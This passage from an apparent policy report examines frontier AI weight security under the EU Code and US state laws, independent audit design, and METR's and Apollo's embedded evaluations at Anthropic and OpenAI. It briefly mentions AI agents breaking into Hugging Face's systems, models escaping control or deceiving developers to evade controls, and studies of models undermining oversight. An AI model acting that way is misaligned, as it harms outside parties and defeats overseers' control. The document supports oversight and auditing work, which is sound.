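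Developers can start from a published example. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the third draft of the Code, still ties security to RAND's levels. Its imaginary company reaches SL3 before developing a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons capable of mass casualties, and SL4 or higher before developing one that could substantially automate AI research. According to the example, nobody has yet developed security measures for SL4 or higher. METR (2025) later updated the example for the final Code. Neither version guarantees legal compliance, but linking a security level to a capability gives a company a clearer test than a general promise of adequate security.

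The laws leave much of the wording to the developer, which can make a policy almost impossible to check. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Subject | Wording that is hard to check | Wording an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | We protect weights from sophisticated threats | We aim to stop ten professionals with €1 million and six months, and any employee acting alone; we do not aim to stop a state's top-priority operation |
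| Copies | We carefully control copies of the weights | Each month the security team compares the register with a scan of all company storage |
| Access | We limit access as appropriate | At most 40 named people can work with the weights directly, and a second person approves each request |
| Exceptions | Management may approve exceptions | The head of security approves each exception in writing, for 30 days at most, and reports it to the board |

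### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

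The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics. One topic is the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover insiders, but a company could do so by describing very modest controls.

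Another of the ten topics is the danger from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A company may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, so the public reports required at release would come too late to warn the state.

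| Subject | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
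| Attackers the policy must cover | Professional criminals, insiders and other expected attackers | None named | None named | None named |
| Security of weights | Listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | The company's own published practices | As in California | As in California |
| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment | Part of the framework; regular summaries to the state | Part of the framework | Part of the framework; regular summaries to the state |
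| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Review of the policy | At least every 12 months | At least once a year | Follows the same template | At least once a year |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, given as an example of good practice | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No provisions in the act | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel |
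| Highest fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays its framework requirement for a year, along with an independent audit that neither California nor New York requires. Its rules on incident reports, whistleblower protection and ownership disclosure start in January 2027. The delay makes little difference to a developer that already publishes a framework for California. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

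These laws protect only some whistleblowers. In Illinois, the protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers an unregistered copy of the weights, might not be covered. The state's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees. A company that wants to hear about problems early should open its internal reporting channel to everyone with access, which none of the laws prevents.

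The EU and US states also have different rules on publication. In the EU, a company sends the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. California and Illinois require the company to publish the framework itself on its website. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The easiest way to meet both sets of requirements is to maintain one complete document and produce the public version from it.

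The developer must also avoid overstating its security. The state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A claim that filters covered every user would be false if there were a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A developer that honestly didn't know about the gap might have a defence, but it would have to show that its belief was reasonable. It is safer to claim a control only for systems where somebody has tested it.

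### When a theft has to be reported

A signatory of the EU Code has five days to report the theft of a model's weights after learning that its model is involved, even if nobody has been hurt. In California and Illinois, a developer doesn't have to report a theft that has hurt nobody, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". New York's definitions are closely similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. State officials might therefore learn of a theft only after someone has used the model to injure people.

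| Event | EU Code | California | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A model breaks into another company's systems and does limited damage | 5 days if the breach is serious | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, but only if the harm meets the state's definition | 72 hours, with the same condition |
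| A model escapes control and causes a death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

In both states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The break-in in the table resembles the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One category in the state laws could cover such a case even if it caused no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack qualified, since OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception.

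The policy also needs to define when the reporting deadline starts to run. The EU's five days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and Illinois's 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, the staff who first saw agents reaching the internet were not the ones who handled the later outage. A policy could avoid this gap by requiring staff to send every such observation to one named person the same day, and by treating the company as aware from that moment.

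After the initial report, the Code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report has to explain the root cause, so the company needs logs that show what the model did and which safeguards failed.

### A standard the company writes for itself

The state laws share a weakness. They penalise a company for breaking its own framework but don't set a minimum level of security for the framework to meet. Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, and another promises only "reasonable controls". If each lets an employee copy the weights without anyone else's approval, the first has broken a clear promise and could face a fine, while the second can argue that its controls were reasonable. A company's lawyers may therefore recommend the vaguer wording.

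A company that is about to miss its own security standard can also lower the standard first. California requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. If the law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to give reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard covers, but the law would not have stopped the change.

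The fines add little pressure. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest these duties cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security and related work. If each costs $400,000 a year, the company spends $1 million on them in about six days. A company could be fined more than once for several violations, and a public case would also damage its reputation, but the fine alone would rarely justify expensive security.

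California's legislators chose this approach deliberately. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". The argument for it is that detailed rules go out of date quickly. AI agents, for example, have already made RAND's 2024 attacker classes partly outdated. A law that copied RAND's list could have kept companies working on old measures while new attacks went unaddressed.

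Industry made a similar argument about the EU Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called some of the draft's provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and warned that they would use up limited resources for risk management without clear benefit. Detailed public rules could also help attackers prepare for the controls that every company must have.

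These are good arguments against writing a long list of controls into a statute, but they don't rule out a minimum. A law can specify which attackers a company must be able to stop and let the company choose how. The EU Code comes close to this, since it specifies the attackers and allows alternatives to its listed measures. Some basic controls are also slow to go out of date, and in ten years a company will still need to know where every copy of its weights is.

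A company can show officials what it hides from the public, as signatories already do with the AI Office, so secrecy is not a strong objection either. Regulators who receive this information become a target for spies, so they need good security too.

A minimum standard based on attackers would still need regular updates as AI makes the same attackers more capable. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, which may be too slow. The case for flexibility is strongest at SL4 and SL5, where even RAND's experts disagreed about what works, and much weaker for security against criminals and ordinary insiders.

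### How developers have complied

Most large Western developers had a published framework before any state required one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company policies with the EU Code's commitments on safety and security. The comparison listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also included DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but listed no framework for them. The institute grades companies partly on such documents. A good grade shows that a company has made clear promises, but not that it keeps them.

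The published frameworks often let companies avoid firm commitments. They commonly use phrases such as "may consider" for costly decisions, like pausing development, and can leave it unclear who has the final say. Some define risk levels with words like "severe" but give no measurable test. Several companies also judge their risks partly by what competitors do, so a general decline in standards could lower each company's own. Such wording may satisfy a duty to describe an approach, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that a company had violated its framework.

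Frequent revisions, like Anthropic's in 2026, make it harder to show that a company broke its framework, because one first has to establish which version applied at the time. The EU Code requires a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why, and a company would be wise to publish the same record for US readers.

California's attorney general does not appear to have publicly fined a developer under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, but this is weak evidence of good compliance. The state receives published frameworks and the companies' own summaries, which may not reveal that a company has described a control without implementing it. Employees are the most likely source of that information, so the law's narrow definition of who gets protection matters.

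### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law if Congress says so or if a company couldn't obey both. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that pre-empts state rules on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to propose a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress pre-empts it.

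States have continued to legislate anyway. Newsom defended SB 53 as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois passed its law 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers are unlikely to keep their models out of all three states.

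Under all three laws, a state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois accepts only a federal regime that also requires independent audits. In Illinois, breaking the chosen federal standard counts as breaking the state law, so a voluntary federal guideline could become binding on a company that chose to rely on it.

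The effect of pre-emption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal minimum that named the attackers every developer must be able to stop would fix the state laws' main weakness, and states could still go further if Congress let them. A law that only barred states from regulating would leave US developers with voluntary promises again, apart from whatever the EU requires of them. A developer writing its policy now can prepare for either outcome by building it around Illinois's 72-hour deadline and the attackers named in the EU Code.

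## Commissioning an independent audit

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its own security policy. Some developers already allow such checks, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year. Whoever commissions the audit has to decide how much confidence it should give, then agree on its scope, the standard it will use, the auditor and the auditor's rights. It is best to agree on publication rights before the work starts, because a company has a reason to keep unfavourable findings private once it has seen them.

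### What the law asks for

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires the auditor to be independent and to have access to unredacted material. The auditor needs this access because a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the framework it publishes. The public will see an account of the audit, but the act does not expressly give the state a right to the full report. If that account omits details of a serious weakness, officials may have to rely on the developer's cooperation or their general investigative powers.

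The state laws set no minimum level of security, and the audit also can't make up for that, because an auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promises without finding out whether those promises were adequate.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice focuses on testing models. Signatories bring in independent evaluators to assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Outside security reviews are a separate measure, which signatories carry out "as appropriate". A developer could therefore complete its external evaluation without an outside review of how it stores the weights.

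The US government has so far relied on pledges. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could therefore keep this promise by having a model tested instead of having its security audited. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would put an audit clause into federal law. The bill's wording would also matter in Illinois, which accepts a federal substitute for its own law only if the substitute includes independent audits.

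### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can give, and each level includes the access allowed at the levels below it.

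| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, queried with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff from across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
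| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any system or decision; continuous monitoring data | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure; facilities, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

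Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the baseline for every frontier developer and recommend that those with the most advanced models aim for AAL-2 in the near term. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They designed AAL-4 partly to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

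AAL-1 is too low for assessing weight security. An auditor at that level mostly queries the model and accepts the company's word on everything else, which reveals little about whether someone could copy the weights. AAL-2 can detect failures of basic security controls and gaps between policy and practice, so a buyer worried about theft should start there. At $1 million, such an audit would cost about as much as Illinois's highest fine for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to buy one.

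### Scope

The narrowest audit covers one model. It is quick and gives a clear answer to a limited question, which may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether one product's filters work. But readers may mistake a good result for one system for a good result for the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may see only the best-behaved of a developer's many models, or someone may loosen a filter after the audit. A company may also protect its public service well while leaving its training systems and weight storage exposed.

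An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public service in early 2026 would have found the biological weapons filters running, while tens of thousands of contractors were using the models without those filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The timing of tests can cause the same error. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place the company uses it.

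An audit of weight security should cover every system that holds the weights or can access them, including research clusters, backups and rented machines. The auditor can start with the company's register of copies, but also has to search the storage systems independently to find any copies that aren't in the register.

### The standard

An auditor can check the company against its own safety framework, against an outside benchmark such as RAND's SL3, or against a general security standard. The framework sets out the company's public promises, which some states legally require it to keep, but a weak framework is easy to satisfy. RAND's levels specify which attackers the company should stop, but applying them takes more judgement, so two auditors may disagree.

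Many companies already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate to show customers. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns for yearly checks during that time.

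These documents are good evidence that a company follows routine security practices, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, reviewing permissions and having a procedure for handling break-ins. But the audits mostly examine controls the company chose for risks it identified, and neither document certifies that those controls would stop a particular class of attacker, such as a ten-person criminal team trying to steal the model's weights.

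The company also decides which systems the examination covers. A certificate for the service that customers use may not cover the research cluster that stores the model weights. A buyer should ask for the system description in the SOC 2 report and for the ISO 27001 statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted or excluded and its reasons. If the systems that hold the weights don't appear in these documents, the certificate isn't evidence about their security.

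There is no agreed standard for frontier developers, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are also none for what evaluators working inside them may see or how they should report it. The lack of standards is a reason to publish the chosen criteria with the result, but not to postpone the audit. The auditor can give one opinion on whether the company follows its own policy and another on whether its controls would stop the attackers in SL3. A single combined verdict would hide cases where a company follows its policy but its controls would not stop those attackers.

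### Who does the audit, and who pays

In most audits of company accounts, the company being audited pays the auditor. This is simple, and the company has an incentive to cooperate with a service it has bought, but the auditor also has an incentive to keep the client happy. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture illustrates the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

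Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. Its own criteria bar evaluators from depending financially on the company they evaluate. A $1 billion joint programme and a large commercial relationship with that company are hard to reconcile with that rule, even if the evaluator's testers are scrupulous.

METR, the non-profit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, avoids part of this problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, only free use of the company's models. But an unpaid evaluator can still lack independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research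 centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which partly eases the concern about social ties. The concern about authority remains because an evaluator who works inside a company by invitation can lose access after an unwelcome report, and only a law or a binding contract can prevent that.

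Brundage and colleagues propose independence requirements that get stricter at each level. At AAL-2, auditors would spread their income over several clients, disclose their terms and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Such oversight would reduce the risk that companies choose the most lenient firm, but it would not help if the overseer depended on the same few experts as the auditors.

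There are very few such experts. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at one company, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Money is less scarce, since Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, enough to pay for 200 audits at the lowest estimate for AAL-2.

Auditing weight security also requires skills that specialists in AI evaluation may lack, such as breaking into a cloud account or checking the settings on a storage system. A lead auditor can hire a conventional security firm for this work and remain responsible for the overall conclusion. Accrediting auditors would help buyers choose between them, but strict rules imposed too early could exclude the small organisations with the most experience of frontier models.

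### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company has no veto over what the METR staff publish.

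OpenAI followed on 16 November by making narrower agreements with four organisations, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo are working there for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the questions. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, is conducting a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

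| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
| Choice of questions | Broad | Within an agreed subject |
| Publication | No company veto; some required redactions | Reports or selected findings, depending on the assessor; redaction of confidential information |
| Use of staff interviews | Part of the access | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing what employees tell it |

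Broad access lets an evaluator investigate leads that nobody expected when signing the contract. Narrow access exposes fewer secrets and makes it clearer when the work is finished, but it can leave the main question unanswered. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

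OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but AI safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. The term that lets Apollo publicly explain how OpenAI's limits affected its work is worth copying, because even a failed assessment should then tell readers why it failed.

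None of the four assessments OpenAI has described covers the theft of model weights. METR's published reviews of Anthropic concern the behaviour of its models and the pace of its research. Although both companies have given outsiders unusual access, neither has yet published an independent opinion on whether a criminal group could steal one of its models.

#### The auditor as a security risk

Outside auditors with deep access are also potential insider threats. A spy may find it easier to recruit someone at a small non-profit than at a large developer, and an auditor's notes on weak controls would help any attacker. An auditor who works for several companies could carry secrets between them.

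An auditor of weight security rarely needs to read the weights, but does need to see logs, settings and lists of permissions, and to talk to the staff who manage them. Any test that requires the weights can run inside the developer's protected systems, with the auditor receiving only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company devices, work on the premises and separate teams that each see part of the evidence. They also want the test environment to prevent the company from watching or influencing the auditor's tests. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on protected Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

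The auditor's accounts should also follow the rules the auditor is checking, including two-party approval and an end date. If the auditor receives a permanent login that can copy the weights, it should report that as a failure to follow those rules.

### Evidence and sampling

If the developer claims that two people approve every request for access to its weights, the auditor can collect several kinds of evidence about this claim.

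| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager's written statement | The company believes the rule applies | The manager may be wrong |
| The settings of the storage system | The control exists on that system | Another system may hold a second copy |
| A sample of access grants | How often people followed the rule | Access that nobody logged can't appear in the sample |
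| An attempted theft by testers | The control stopped those testers | A more capable attacker may succeed |

For the sample, the auditor draws access grants at random and checks each for a genuine second approval. If a share r of all grants break the rule, the chance of finding at least one violation in n checks is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If 1 per cent of access grants break the rule, an auditor who checks 100 grants has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). With 300 checks, the chance rises to 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Finding no violations in 300 checks is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Reaching the same confidence for a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks.

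Even a low rate of violations may be too high, because a thief needs to copy the model only once. If there are 10,000 access grants and one was used for the theft, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Software can compare all 10,000 grants with the approval records, so auditors should reserve sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the reason given for a request was true.

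The calculation also assumes that the list is complete, so it is unreliable if someone can tamper with the list. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 grants break the rule, and someone removes 90 of those from the records before the auditor arrives. The remaining ten are about 0.1 per cent of the list, and the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95 per cent to about 26 per cent. If all 100 are removed, the chance is zero, however many grants the auditor checks. The company could do this to deceive the auditor, but a rogue administrator could also do it and deceive both the company and the auditor.

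To detect hidden copies or models, the auditor needs records that the suspect can't edit. It can start from the cloud provider's own logs, rather than the company's list of approvals, and check that each copy was approved. It can also compare records of computing use with the list of known models, since a hidden model still uses chips. Protected channels for whistleblowers help because concealment usually involves more than one person. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

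Even so, they don't expect an AAL-2 audit to detect sophisticated fraud. METR has said its 2025 practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. A clean AAL-2 report is therefore evidence against carelessness, but only weak evidence against deceit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of what deep access can achieve. It assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This indirectly affects how much protection the model weights need, because a model that speeds up research is a more attractive target for states.

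The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so most of it took place before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement. METR held about fifteen staff interviews and received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR could therefore judge how Anthropic interpreted its data but had limited means of verifying that the data were genuine. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 on a single subject, but without the independent testing that level calls for.

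Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that a combined score from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

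METR also collected much weaker evidence from informal polls, in which staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. People who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and any extra experiments they run may find nothing.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence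 it could and could not discuss.

The benchmark results that remain public are compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly three times the old rate. Readers who accept METR's figure of about two are therefore relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the withheld details could help other companies go faster.

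That reason is plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for a given redaction, so the contract has to limit redactions in advance.

- The company may redact only on listed grounds, such as personal data, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's terms with Apollo rule out a request made simply because a finding is unfavourable.
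- The auditor may say where each redaction is and how it affects the conclusions.
- The board and a government body receive the unredacted report, under security rules suited to its contents.
- Someone other than the company settles disputes within a fixed time.

It also helps to give an auditor both the full and public versions of a document, so the auditor can say whether the redactions changed the argument, even if it can't reveal what was removed. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

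#### The August risk report

Such a comparison led to METR's sharpest criticism of Anthropic. In the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

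The public sentence was defensible if read literally, so a reader who had not seen the private version could not have challenged it. The difference also had consequences under Anthropic's own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

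Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review of another part of the same report, published as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had no records or interviews to check the report against. An unredacted review can therefore rest on less evidence than a heavily redacted one, so readers need to know both what the auditor saw and what the company removed.

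### Follow-up and repetition

After receiving the auditor's report, the company should give each finding an owner and a deadline, and the auditor should test the fixes. Letting the company fix problems before the report is published gets them fixed sooner and keeps attackers from reading about an open weakness. It can also make a poor system look good, unless the published report includes the original findings.

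METR provided a good example of an independent audit in May 2026, when it published two reviews of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) judged that the original section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and poorly designed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes, but it kept the original review public and recommended that people read that one.

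METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. A buyer who wants an opinion on that has to include it in the audit's scope.

How often an audit should be repeated depends on how quickly the things it covers change. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review of governance and general security once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a new release or an incident, and continuous automated checks on settings that can change overnight. Illinois's yearly audit corresponds only to the first of these. An audit of Anthropic's access controls in March 2026 would have been out of date by early summer because the company hardened its security that spring.

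The audit report should list the changes and incidents that would make its conclusions out of date. For weight security, reasonable triggers are a new data centre or cloud partner, a new route for using the model, a change in who may approve access, and any theft or attempted theft that got past a control. The company should have to tell the auditor about any of these within days.

A company also has to decide whether to keep the same auditor each year. A returning auditor knows the systems and can tell whether an old problem has come back, but may become too close to the staff or reluctant to admit having missed something. A new auditor is more sceptical but spends the first weeks learning where everything is. Because so few organisations are qualified, replacing auditors regularly may not be practical yet. A company can instead keep its lead auditor for several years and hire a different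 security firm each year to try to steal the model weights.

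## Judging from outside whether the controls work

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent audit of how well it protects its model weights from theft. Regulators, journalists and customers must therefore rely on weaker evidence, such as the companies' own reports, outside ratings, attempted break-ins and past failures.

### Ranking the evidence

To weigh a piece of evidence, it helps to ask how much more likely it would be if the controls worked than if they didn't. In terms of odds, the rule is

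odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the controls work ÷ chance of it if they don't).

Suppose 95 per cent of developers with good security would announce that their weights are well protected, and so would 90 per cent of those with poor security. These figures are invented, but nearly every company describes its security as strong. The announcement would multiply the odds that a developer's security is good by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who had put the chance at 50 per cent should raise it only to about 51 per cent.

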